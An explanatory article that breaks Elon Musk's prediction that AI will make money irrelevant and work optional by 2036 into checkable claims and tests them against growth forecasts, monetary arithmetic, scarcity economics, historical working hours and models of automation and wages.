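# Will AI make money irrelevant and work optional within a decade? What the productivity estimates, growth models and tests show

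## What exactly has been predicted, and how can it be broken into checkable claims?

Some of the people who build and finance artificial intelligence (AI) predict that it will end the need to work for a living. They argue that AI systems will do the thinking and robots the physical work, producing so many goods and services that jobs become optional and money loses its purpose. This is often called post-scarcity, meaning that goods are so abundant that nobody needs prices to ration them. The best-known proponent of this prediction is Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and SpaceX, a rocket company that now also builds AI models. In July 2026, Musk gave 2036 as the year it would come true. Economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth mostly expect much smaller changes, though their figures also differ widely.

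The prediction is hard to check as it stands because Musk has worded it differently on different occasions, and because it combines several claims, some of which could turn out true and others false.

### What Musk has said, and when

Musk has talked about abundance for years. In October 2022, he told Tesla's investors that Optimus would make nearly everything free except what people deliberately keep scarce (Fortune, 2022).

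The prediction with a time span comes from a panel at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November 2025. Musk predicted that work would be optional in the long term, which he said might mean 10 or 20 years. He compared it to growing vegetables, which some people still do because they like it, even though anyone can buy them in a shop. He gave no date for money becoming irrelevant. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* (2025), he guessed that this would happen "at some point in the future" if AI and robotics kept improving, and added that electricity and mass would still be constraints. But the headline of Rogelberg's *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (2026) applies the same time span to money.

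In January 2026 Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement "in 10 or 20 years", because it would not matter, as Fortune (2026) reported. The 2036 date comes from a later interview, The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). The magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, opened by asking what the world would look like in ten years if Musk succeeded. Musk worked out that this meant 2036 and forecast "amazing abundance". When she asked how his companies would earn anything in such a world, he answered, "Money won't matter in 2036." The ten-year horizon therefore came from her question, though Musk adopted the year without hesitation and called his answer a prediction. He qualified it by saying that a third world war could derail everything and that people would still need money in the meantime.

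In November 2025 Musk gave a time span for work becoming optional but no date for money becoming irrelevant. In July 2026 he gave a year for money, while optional work would come "eventually", in the wording of Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, a reprint of the magazine's own article about the interview.

Two months later, Musk again made the prediction without giving a year. In a September 2026 interview with the state-owned China Media Group, he predicted a "universal high income" and said it was not clear to him that money would even matter in the future, which is vaguer and more hedged than the July statement. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, notes that Musk has repeatedly pushed back the timeline for such predictions. On 29 October he wrote on X, which he owns, that saving for the distant future is pointless given the abundance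 to come, again without giving a year (quoted in Mint, *Should you stop saving for retirement?*, 2026).

The date in one of Musk's supporting forecasts has slipped. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than all humans within five years, or by 2029. In the July 2026 interview he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in "around five years", or about 2031. Because the date moved back two years in a little over two years, the forecast is a poor guide to timing. The slip is weaker evidence against the direction he predicted, since AI improved a great deal in between.

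### The measures behind the argument

Checking these predictions requires a few standard economic measures. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. To compare years, statisticians remove the effect of inflation, so that growth means more goods and services, not just higher prices. GDP divided by population is output per person, the usual rough measure of how rich a country is on average.

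Labour productivity is output, adjusted for inflation, per hour worked. It links to output per person through a simple identity:

output per person = labour productivity × hours worked per person

A country can therefore get richer while its people work less, but only if output per hour rises faster than hours fall.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. Economists find it by subtraction:

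TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The labour share and the capital share are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Suppose the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%, and that hours grow by 1%, capital by 3% and output by 3%. Extra hours account for 0.6 points of the growth and extra capital for 1.2 points, which leaves 1.2 points of TFP growth. People usually read TFP growth as a measure of better technology and organisation, but because it is a remainder, it also includes measurement errors.

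These distinctions matter because forecasters use different units. Wachter's 2026 paper on AI investment gives the best-known low estimate, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, as about 0.7 points of total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. A comparison by Potlogea and Ho, who write for the research institute Epoch AI, gives it as less than 2% of GDP over the same period.

### How far apart the growth forecasts are

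In a February 2026 talk, the Stanford economist Nick Bloom used two forecasts to show the range of predictions. As Balsinde summarises it in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20% a year, while Acemoglu projects about half a percent of extra growth in total over a decade.

Some forecasts go higher than Amodei's. OODA Loop cites the essay "Situational Awareness", in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. It also cites a post by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, endorsed by Musk, that recommends planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop reads that as growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could also mean two or three doublings over the decade, which would require about 15 to 23% a year. The article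 that OODA Loop summarises describes even double-digit growth in rich countries as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates forecasts that fall between the extremes. In 2023, analysts at Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expected 2.8 points. A more recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The median AI company employee's growth forecast was far below Amodei's range.

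A disagreement of a few percentage points about annual growth becomes much larger over a decade because growth compounds. An economy that grows at an annual rate g for ten years becomes (1 + g)¹⁰ times its original size.

| Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Years to double | A forecast at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 35 | Medium-run baseline for the US |
| 3.5% | 1.41 | 20 | That baseline plus Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points |
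| 10% | 2.6 | 7.3 | Low end of Amodei's range |
| 20% | 6.2 | 3.8 | High end of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 13.8 | 2.6 | Aschenbrenner |

Musk's own forecasts are spread across this table. On 24 December 2025 he posted that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months, and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a fair proxy for economic growth. ForkLog, which reproduces the post, takes it to be about the United States. The double-digit forecast falls due between late December 2026 and late June 2027, so it can soon be checked against official statistics. Growth of 100% a year for a decade would multiply output by 1,024.

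In September 2026 Musk gave a much lower figure to ministers at a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Tells G20 Leaders AI Could Add $30 Trillion Yearly* quotes him as saying that AI will probably enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30%, or $20 to 30 trillion a year. He called this a rough estimate and gave no date. If it took ten years, growth would be 1.8 to 2.7 points a year higher, similar to the estimates from Goldman Sachs and Baily's group. But Musk was mainly describing AI that works on a computer. With humanoid robots, he said, the gain could be ten times larger, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy*. That would make the economy three to four times its present size. Reaching that size in a decade would take growth of about 12 to 15% a year, which is within Amodei's range, so the robots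 account for nearly all of the difference between an ordinary optimistic forecast and an extraordinary one.

### Four claims

Growth, even very fast growth, is only one part of what Musk predicts. The whole prediction needs four things to be true:

1. Machines can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay.
2. Output per person multiplies.
3. People without wages receive a good income.
4. Prices stop rationing goods.

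"Work will be optional" depends on the third claim, because people can turn down a job only if they can live well without it. "Money won't matter" depends on the fourth. Each claim can be true while the next is false, though Musk often talks as if each one brings about the next.

AI could become capable of most work while economic output stays ordinary. Musk told the G20 meeting that AI would probably do anything digital by the end of 2027, but warned that much of the hardware might sit idle for lack of electricity. By his figures, production of AI chips is growing by 40 to 50% a year, electricity generation outside China is growing by only 10 to 20%, and the shortfall could reach 15 gigawatts by 2027. Machines without power add nothing to GDP, however capable they are. Cost could also hold back output. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that robots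 remain expensive and highly specialised, and that gains tend to shrink in a technology that engineers have been improving for two centuries. She agrees with Musk that work is heading towards full automation but doubts his timeline.

Capable machines may not reduce the demand for workers. On the November 2025 panel, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave radiology as an example. In the transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he recalls predictions that radiologists would be the first to lose their jobs to AI, and says that hospitals are instead hiring more of them because AI speeds up the reading of scans, which lets radiologists see more patients. This is an anecdote, and Huang's company sells AI chips. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job, so the example does not test what would happen if machines could do all of it. It does show why nobody can infer unemployment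 from a machine's skill at one task.

Output can also multiply without reaching people who have no wages. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist as bullish on AI as Musk, made this point about the 2036 prediction, writing on X that money will not matter by then "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla has warned that AI could leave a small elite thriving while everyone else faces economic instability, and he favours a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

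Workers could become poorer even as the economy grows, because total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output grows by 20% a year for ten years, to 6.2 times its present level, while the labour share falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages would then be 0.62 times what they are today. Workers as a group would be more than a third poorer unless they owned some of the machines or the government paid them. GDP growth would be the same in either case.

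Musk wants the US Treasury to provide a universal high income by sending people cheques. When Minton Beddoes asked where the revenue would come from, he replied that the government could create the money, because output would grow faster than the money supply and prices would fall. He expects to pay "many trillions" in tax himself and says he is fine with that. He has not said how large the cheques would be or when they would start, and he has conceded that the transition will be bumpy. Even if growth does speed up, sending the cheques would still be a political decision.

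Generous cheques are worth having only if shops still take money for goods, in which case prices would still determine who gets what. That outcome would satisfy the income claim but contradict the price claim. The most likely reconciliation is that Musk means the cheques for the transition and the end of money for afterwards, which fits his remark that people will need money between now and 2036. But then the income would have to arrive, become universal and lose its purpose within ten years. Musk's own caveats also imply that prices would still have a role, because electricity and mass stay limited in the 2025 version, and whatever people choose to keep scarce stays limited in the 2022 version.

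The prediction requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If the first claim has an 80% chance, and each later claim has an 80% chance once the ones before it come true, the chance of all four is about 41%. With 70% in place of 80%, it is about 24%. These percentages are illustrations, and they leave out the deadline, which lowers the odds further.

The claims also differ in how easily they can be checked. Musk's capability claim has dates: he predicts that AI will be able to do nearly all digital work by the end of 2027, and that within ten years there will be more than a billion humanoid robots, each at least five times as productive as a person. Those robots would equal five billion extra workers, more than the number of people employed today. The output claim also has a number and a date, double-digit growth by mid-2027. The income claim has neither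 an amount nor a date, and the price claim has a year in some versions but not in others.

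## Could money stop mattering if machines produced almost everything?

Whether money could stop mattering depends on what people use it for. Economists usually say it has three functions. It is a means of payment, which people hand over for goods and accept for work. It is a unit of account, which lets them compare the price of a flight with a month's rent. It is also a store of value, which lets them earn now and spend later.

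Abundance would weaken some of these functions more than others. If robots made bread so cheaply that shops gave it away, nobody would need money to get bread. People would also have less reason to save for old age, which is the reasoning behind Musk's advice about retirement. The unit of account would be the hardest to do without, because a person or machine would still have to decide whether a tonne of copper should go into a power line or a robot. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* points out that insurance and loans also need a common unit. Abundance would not remove the risks behind them.

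### Musk's argument

In the July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk listed food, housing, transport and entertainment as reasons people want money, and asked why anyone would need it if robots and AI supplied more of these than a person could consume.

Musk had given a fuller version in November 2025 to the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He described money as a database for allocating labour, meaning that people who hold it can direct the work of others. A trillion dollars is useless on a desert island, he argued, because there is nobody to hire, and by the same logic money loses its purpose once machines do all the work. He also said that AI will at some point have satisfied every wish people can think of. When Kamath raised the idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, Musk agreed that nobody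 needs ten marshmallows.

One objection is that the owners of the machines would keep the output. Ben Thompson finds the whole scenario implausible, but in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* he gives the best reply on Musk's side. If AI could do every job, he argues, it could do every job for everyone, and a person whose material desires were already met might not care who owned the robots.

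Before that point, people would live on the Treasury cheques. Musk's argument that new money can pay for them without inflation depends on his definition of inflation as the ratio of money to goods and services. He expects deflation, a general fall in prices, to be the real problem. He told Kamath that US output would probably start to outgrow the money supply within about three years, or by late 2028.

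### Testing the argument with the quantity equation

Economists write the link between money and prices as the quantity equation:

MV = PY

In the quantity equation, MV = PY, M is the amount of money in the economy, V (velocity) is the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on new output, P is the price level and Y is output adjusted for inflation. Both sides equal total spending, so the equation is true by definition. It becomes a theory only when someone adds an assumption, usually that V stays constant. Musk's ratio is the quantity equation with V held constant.

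If output grows by 20% in a year, money grows by 10% and velocity does not change, the new price level is 1.10 ÷ 1.20 = 0.917 times the old one, so prices fall by about 8%. Musk is therefore right that a government can create money while prices fall. The table shows how much it could hand out, assuming output growth of 20%, constant velocity, and a money stock that starts at 70% of a year's output.

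| Growth of money | Change in prices | New money, as a share of the previous year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −16.7% | 0% |
| 10% | −8.3% | 7% |
| 20% | 0% | 14% |
| 30% | +8.3% | 21% |

The last column shows the most that newly created money could contribute to the cheques if the government created all of it. Today commercial banks create most new money by lending. Cheques worth 14% of output would be very large by present standards, but they would replace less than a quarter of wages, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts at about 60% of the economy. If output doubled in a year, a rate Musk has called possible, the government could create money worth 70% of the previous year's output with no inflation, which is more than all wages. So by the plan's own arithmetic, the cheques could replace wages only if growth were extraordinary. They would also have to shrink whenever growth slowed,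 unless taxes made up the difference.

Realtid's *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, a Swedish article, reports that the economist Sanjeev Sanyal called the proposal economically unsustainable. It sums up the criticism as the classic objection that extra money erodes the value of existing dollars, whatever happens to productivity. This is only partly right, because in the example existing dollars still gain value, though less than they would have without the new money. Prices fall by 8% instead of 17%, so people who already hold dollars pay for the cheques by missing out on part of the fall.

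People would still need money if prices fell. A basket of goods that costs $100 today would cost $92 after one year of this deflation and $42 after ten, and someone without $42 would still go without. Deflation would also make money more attractive to hold, since cash would buy 9% more each year at no risk. Musk's forecast of deflation is therefore hard to reconcile with his forecast that money will not matter. If people responded by holding on to their dollars, velocity would drop and prices would fall further. A 5% drop in velocity would turn the 8% fall in prices into one of almost 13%.

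Deflation also raises the real value of existing debts, as Fortune (2026) notes in an article on Musk's hope that AI will solve the US debt crisis. Musk could still be right, because total spending in the example grows by 10% a year and the income that the government can tax grows roughly as fast. A household whose pay fell along with prices would have a harder time, since its loan repayments would not fall.

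The equation also uses one average price, which hides differences between individual prices. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* objects that prices are relative and that AI will not expand output evenly. Prices could fall 8% on average if three-quarters of what people buy became 15% cheaper and the rest became 12% more expensive. Whether money would still matter depends mostly on what is in that remaining quarter.

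### What would stay scarce

Land is the clearest example of something that would stay scarce, because robots can build more flats in Manhattan but cannot add land there. Economist Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) adds natural beaches, historical artefacts, and fast routes such as restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths. Energy might become cheap on average and still run short at peak times, aside from any limits on how quickly power plants can be built.

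Computing power could become more or less valuable. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, debated this with Trammell on Patel's podcast. Trammell pointed out that the value of a given amount of computation has halved roughly every 18 months for decades, because supply grew faster than the uses people had for it. But Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, costs more to rent now than three years ago, even though newer chips are better and far more computing power exists. Smarter models have made each chip more valuable.

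Human attention stays scarce because a day has 24 hours. Fortune (2026) cites Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that an abundance of information produces a scarcity of attention. This scarcity partly supports Musk's argument, since limited time also limits how much anyone can consume, but it weakens the argument wherever people want the attention of a particular surgeon, teacher or performer.

Some goods stay scarce no matter how many of them machines make, because their value depends on other people not having them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods. In experiments that Imas describes in *What will be scarce?*, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random subset of participants could not get one. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off to each other. In a later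 experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%.

Companies and governments compete in the same way. Trammell lists weapons, lawyers, marketing and cybersecurity as areas where each side cares about having more than its rival. If robots doubled everyone's supply, neither side would be closer to having enough.

When machine-made goods become cheaper, scarce goods can become more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows this with a small model in which people consume machine-made goods, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that firms can also turn into machine-made goods. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource and firms use 60 of them, leaving 40 for people to consume directly. If people value land and the resource equally, they also spend 40 on land. If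 automation cuts the 60 units to 20, spending on land rises to 80, and its price doubles because the supply is fixed. But if people buy so many more of the cheaper goods that production still uses 60 units, the price of land does not change.

Song's model contains no real-world data, so it cannot show which case would occur. But it does pose a problem for Musk's argument. He expects people to reach a point where they want nothing more from robots, and in the model that is when they bid the most for what robots cannot make.

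### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained why services such as teaching and live music keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose an hour of work produces either ten shirts or one haircut, so a haircut costs as much as ten shirts. Better machines raise shirt output to 100 an hour, while a haircut still takes an hour. Barbers must earn about as much as shirt workers or they will change jobs, so a haircut now costs about as much as 100 shirts.

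If robots made all the shirts, barbers could no longer leave for factory jobs, and this version of the argument would weaken. Imas relies more on a second mechanism, that people want different things as they get richer. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. People eat more than they did then but spend a smaller share of their income on food, and they buy other things with the rest. Imas expects the next shift to be towards care, education, hospitality and other services in which the human being is part of what the customer wants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly forecasts that the cost of doing tasks will fall towards zero while status, proof of origin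 and human checking become relatively more expensive.

Trammell doubts that such goods will dominate spending. In the US, mining makes up 1.2% of GDP, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%. When one product is scarce, companies invent substitutes. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, because competitors brought out so many other drinks. He also imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra income on singers, because they could not foresee cars and smartphones.

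If Trammell is right, land and human performers will take up only a small part of people's budgets, which seems to support Musk's view. But his reasoning undermines Musk's other premise, that wants run out, because new inventions keep giving people something else to buy, and the latest ones are scarce when they first appear. Trammell's view seems the better guide to the past, but nobody has data on how people behave when machines can do everything. Under either view, some people still get goods that others do not.

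### Sharing out scarce goods without money

Without prices, societies have to ration scarce goods some other way. The Daily Economy lists queues, quotas and decisions by officials, none of which makes the goods less scarce. Another method is to give everyone an equal budget of points that they cannot trade. This guarantees equal access, which a market does not. Song shows that when people want different things, the ban on trading prevents swaps that would benefit both sides. Somebody who cares little about beaches, for example, cannot swap beach points for something else.

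Musk told Kamath that money would disappear in the long term and that power generation would become the de facto currency, because governments cannot create energy by passing a law. Kamath objected that if satellites can collect more solar energy than anyone could use, energy cannot store wealth. Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth, and that people only accumulate numbers in a database that let them influence what others do.

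Energy credits would be a form of money if people could trade them. Suppose everyone received a monthly allowance of credits and every good had a price in kilowatt-hours. People would pay with the credits, compare prices in them and, unless the credits expired, save them. Those are the three functions of money. The supply would be tied to power stations, much as the gold standard tied money to gold. If people could not trade the credits, they would be ration coupons. The same applies to credits for computing power.

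Energy would also be a poor measure of value if prices reflected only the energy used in production. Two identical houses, one on a beach and one beside a motorway, take about the same energy to build. At equal prices, there would be a long queue for the beach house. If its price could rise until the queue disappeared, the price would reflect how much people wanted the house, as prices do now.

Iain Banks's Culture novels, which Musk recommends as the best picture of the future he has read, offer a better case for a world without money. In them, vastly intelligent machines run society and people have almost anything they ask for. A single AI system that planned all production might need no visible prices. It would still have to weigh one use of copper or beachfront against another, which amounts to keeping a private unit of account. People would also have to accept its decisions about who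 got scarce goods such as beach houses.

### What would count as money mattering less

Musk predicted that money would disappear, but he also told Kamath, more cautiously, that its relevance would decline dramatically. Statisticians could measure such a decline.

One possible measure is the share of consumption that nobody pays for at any stage. This excludes state schools and search engines that carry advertising, which are free to the user but paid for by somebody else. Today that share consists largely of what people do for each other unpaid, such as cooking at home. If machine-made food, transport and medical care joined it, money would matter less in an obvious sense. A fall in the share of income spent on necessities would be weaker evidence, because the share spent on food has already fallen and people found other uses for the money.

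Pay is another indicator of whether money still matters. Lichtenberg reports that one person replying to Khosla's post argued that police officers, doctors and nurses will not work for free. If money mattered less, employers would have to offer far more of it to fill unpleasant or dangerous jobs that machines had not taken over, and eventually no sum would be enough.

Finally, if extra money bought nothing worth having, most people would stop saving it, insuring it or fighting over inheritances, and the gap between large and small fortunes would stop mattering. But some people might keep fortunes for other reasons. Trammell expects some rich people to compete over who owns the most, and Musk told The Economist that his wealth mainly gives him control over the direction of his companies. Surveys would therefore need to ask people why they hold wealth as well as how much.

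## What would make work optional, and for whom?

Work is optional for people who can live at the standard their society accepts without working for pay, such as a pensioner who owns a house outright or someone living on inherited shares. An unemployed person also has no job, but wants one and usually lives worse without it. Some statistics, such as labour force participation, do not distinguish the two cases. Participation falls by the same amount whether a 55-year-old retires on investments or gives up looking for work after a year of rejections. Distinguishing them requires asking what people live on and whether they would take a job.

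### Keynes's 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and work would be nearly optional. This required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year, so his forecast, unlike Musk's, did not depend on a break with past trends. He thought people would still work, mainly because they would want something to do, and that three hours a day would be enough.

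Keynes distinguished between needs that people feel whatever others have and needs that come from wanting to be above their neighbours. He thought the desire for superiority might have no limit, but that people would soon satisfy their other needs and turn to "non-economic purposes". He also warned of technological unemployment, when machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it, but he considered this temporary.

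Keynes's growth forecast held up, even though he had assumed there would be no major wars. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, reports that British output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level. Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week was much less accurate. British men's paid work fell from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, still well above the 780 hours that a 15-hour week would require. In Switzerland, according to the think tank Avenir Suisse, income per person is about six times its 1930 level, and the average working week, allowing for holidays, has fallen from about 47 hours to 35. Most of the decline in working hours in rich countries came in the early and middle decades of the twentieth century, and *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024) notes that it has since levelled off.

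Working time fell much more when measured over a lifetime. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect less than five years of retirement, while one in 2011 could expect more than 16, mostly because men were living longer. Paid work fell from 38.5% to 22.8% of his remaining waking hours. Waking time outside paid work rose by 58%, and over two-thirds of that increase came in retirement. Some of the extra time went on housework, which men do more of now that more married women have jobs. Leisure rose by about 42%, though this figure relies on a guess about how much housework men did in 1931.

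Work became optional for older people, though not equally. In 2011 a 20-year-old man with a degree could expect about 19 years of retirement, while one without qualifications could expect fewer than 14.

### Why people kept working

Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also makes each hour off more expensive. If someone's wage rises from £10 to £20 an hour, a four-hour afternoon off costs £80 instead of £40. Keynes implicitly assumed that the first effect would be much stronger than it was. Crafts recounts that other economists point to new products, advertising and the wish to keep up with other people to explain why people kept working more than Keynes expected.

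Crafts adds that people have to pay for their longer retirements. Men who reached 65 in 2011 could expect to live another 18.3 years, compared with 11.4 in 1931, so they needed about 1.6 times the savings to spend the same amount each year. Across a large group of OECD countries, consumption per person more than tripled between 1960 and 2019, while hours worked stayed fairly flat. The economists Brendan Epstein and Miles Kimball suggest that jobs have become more enjoyable.

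These explanations are hard to separate, but necessity cannot be the full explanation. In British time-use diaries from 1974, highly educated men did 320 minutes of paid work a day and less educated men did 356. By 2014 the highly educated men, who could most easily have afforded to work less, were working more than the less educated, at 332 minutes a day compared with 318.

The accepted standard of living has also risen. British output per person has grown fivefold since 1931 while hours have fallen, so a worker of average productivity can now produce in under ten hours what then took a 48-hour week. Hardly anyone works ten hours a week and lives as people did in 1931. If the standard keeps rising with output, a sum that would make work optional today will not be enough in a much richer economy.

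### If computing power could do every job

Keynes expected people's labour to stay valuable and people to choose to sell less of it, whereas Musk expects machines to be able to do everything that people are paid for. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy like the one Musk expects in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power can replace a person, with computers controlling machinery where the work is physical, and that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

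Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or delivering goods, is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. If the amount of it stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work, which he suggests might include hospitality, crafts, design and academic economics, can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive.

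In the model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. Suppose only people made deliveries. Because the number of people is limited, deliveries would become scarcer and more expensive as compute expanded everything else, until it became worthwhile to use compute for them too. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because compute is worth more elsewhere.

The formula for output is then simple. If all work is bottleneck work, it is:

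output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute in the economy, H is the amount needed to replace all the workers, and A is the value that one unit of compute produces. Each worker therefore counts as some extra compute and earns what that compute would produce. If workers cost more, firms would use compute instead, and if they cost less, firms would compete to hire them and free up compute for other uses. People doing supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate the work.

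Suppose there are 100 workers, each unit of compute produces $5,000 a year, and replacing one worker takes 10 units. Each worker then earns $50,000.

| Compute (units) | Total output | Wage | Labour share | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% | $100,000 |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% | $500,000 |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% | $5 million |

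The wage stays the same, but the labour share falls towards zero because nearly all the extra output comes from compute. If the workers own the compute in equal parts, each of them gets $450,000 a year in the second row without working, so their jobs are optional. If one outside investor owns all of it, the technology and GDP are the same, but the workers need their jobs as much as before.

The model gives no dates, but Restrepo's figures allow a rough check on 2036. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, using a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the economy's computers. To match them in ten years, computing capacity would have to multiply by about 2.5 to 5 every year. By Musk's figures, AI chip production is growing far more slowly than that,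 though newer chips are also more powerful. On these numbers, the model gives no reason to expect a labour share near zero by 2036. But the estimates are very uncertain, and AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

### Whether wages would fall

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before. They would produce about 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen if markets already use labour efficiently.

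This argument applies to total wages, not to each person's. How individuals fare depends partly on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise, although some workers fare worse for a time. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. People with a scarce skill lose their wage premium as soon as machines can do the last task that required it.

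Restrepo's argument also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument then fails for wages alone, but shows that wages plus income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would not help a worker who rents a home and owns no land.

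Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already use computers. If wages would be 100 without compute, are 150 now and would be 120 after full automation, workers would still earn more than without compute, as Restrepo finds, but they would lose a fifth of their current pay. The three economists cite research by David Autor and Thompson, who find that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also doubt that pay would keep matching what workers contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

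This objection seems right, because people deciding whether they can afford to stop working will compare their income with what they have now. But even if Restrepo were right about wages, work would not become optional, because people would still have to work to earn them. Income that does not depend on working has to come from owning something or from a transfer.

### What a universal high income would cost

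Sending $40,000 a year to each of about 340 million US residents, children included, would cost the US Treasury $13.6 trillion a year.

US GDP is currently about $33 trillion. *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives $31.1 trillion for the third quarter of 2025, at an annual rate. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) shows growth at annual rates of 4.2% and 5.8% in the next two quarters, before adjusting for inflation. On the same basis, the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported 8.0% for the second quarter of 2026 in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and 6.2% for the third, the latest available, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Combining these rates gives about $33.0 trillion, although revisions will have changed the exact level.

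The table shows what share of GDP the cheques would take now and after ten years of growth, in today's prices and with the same population. The last column shows how large each cheque would have to be for the cheques to keep their present share of GDP.

| Growth per year | GDP | Cost of $40,000 each | Cheque that keeps pace with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $33 trillion | 41% | $40,000 |
| 2% for ten years | $40 trillion | 34% | $49,000 |
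| 10% for ten years | $86 trillion | 16% | $104,000 |
| 20% for ten years | $204 trillion | 7% | $248,000 |

Starting from a rounded GDP of $32 trillion instead gives 43% today and 35%, 16% and 7% after ten years, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact level of GDP. The cheques would take about a third of GDP at 2% growth but would be fairly cheap at 20%.

The cheques take up a smaller share of GDP only because they stay at $40,000 while the economy grows. If they grew with it, they would always cost 41% of GDP. At 20% growth, output per person would reach about $600,000, and someone living on $40,000 would have a fifteenth of that. They could buy at least what $40,000 buys today, and probably more of whatever robots had made cheap. But they would struggle to rent a flat in a popular city, because they would be bidding against much richer people. Whether work was optional for them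 would depend on whether the accepted standard was a fixed basket of goods or a normal place in society.

Some output only replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, so the figures also understate the burden. FRED's *Net national product* (2026), which leaves out that part, was $26.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. The cheques would have taken 52% of it, compared with 44% of GDP in the same quarter. However, the $13.6 trillion total overstates how much money would change hands, because a household that paid $40,000 more in tax and received a $40,000 cheque would be no better or worse off.

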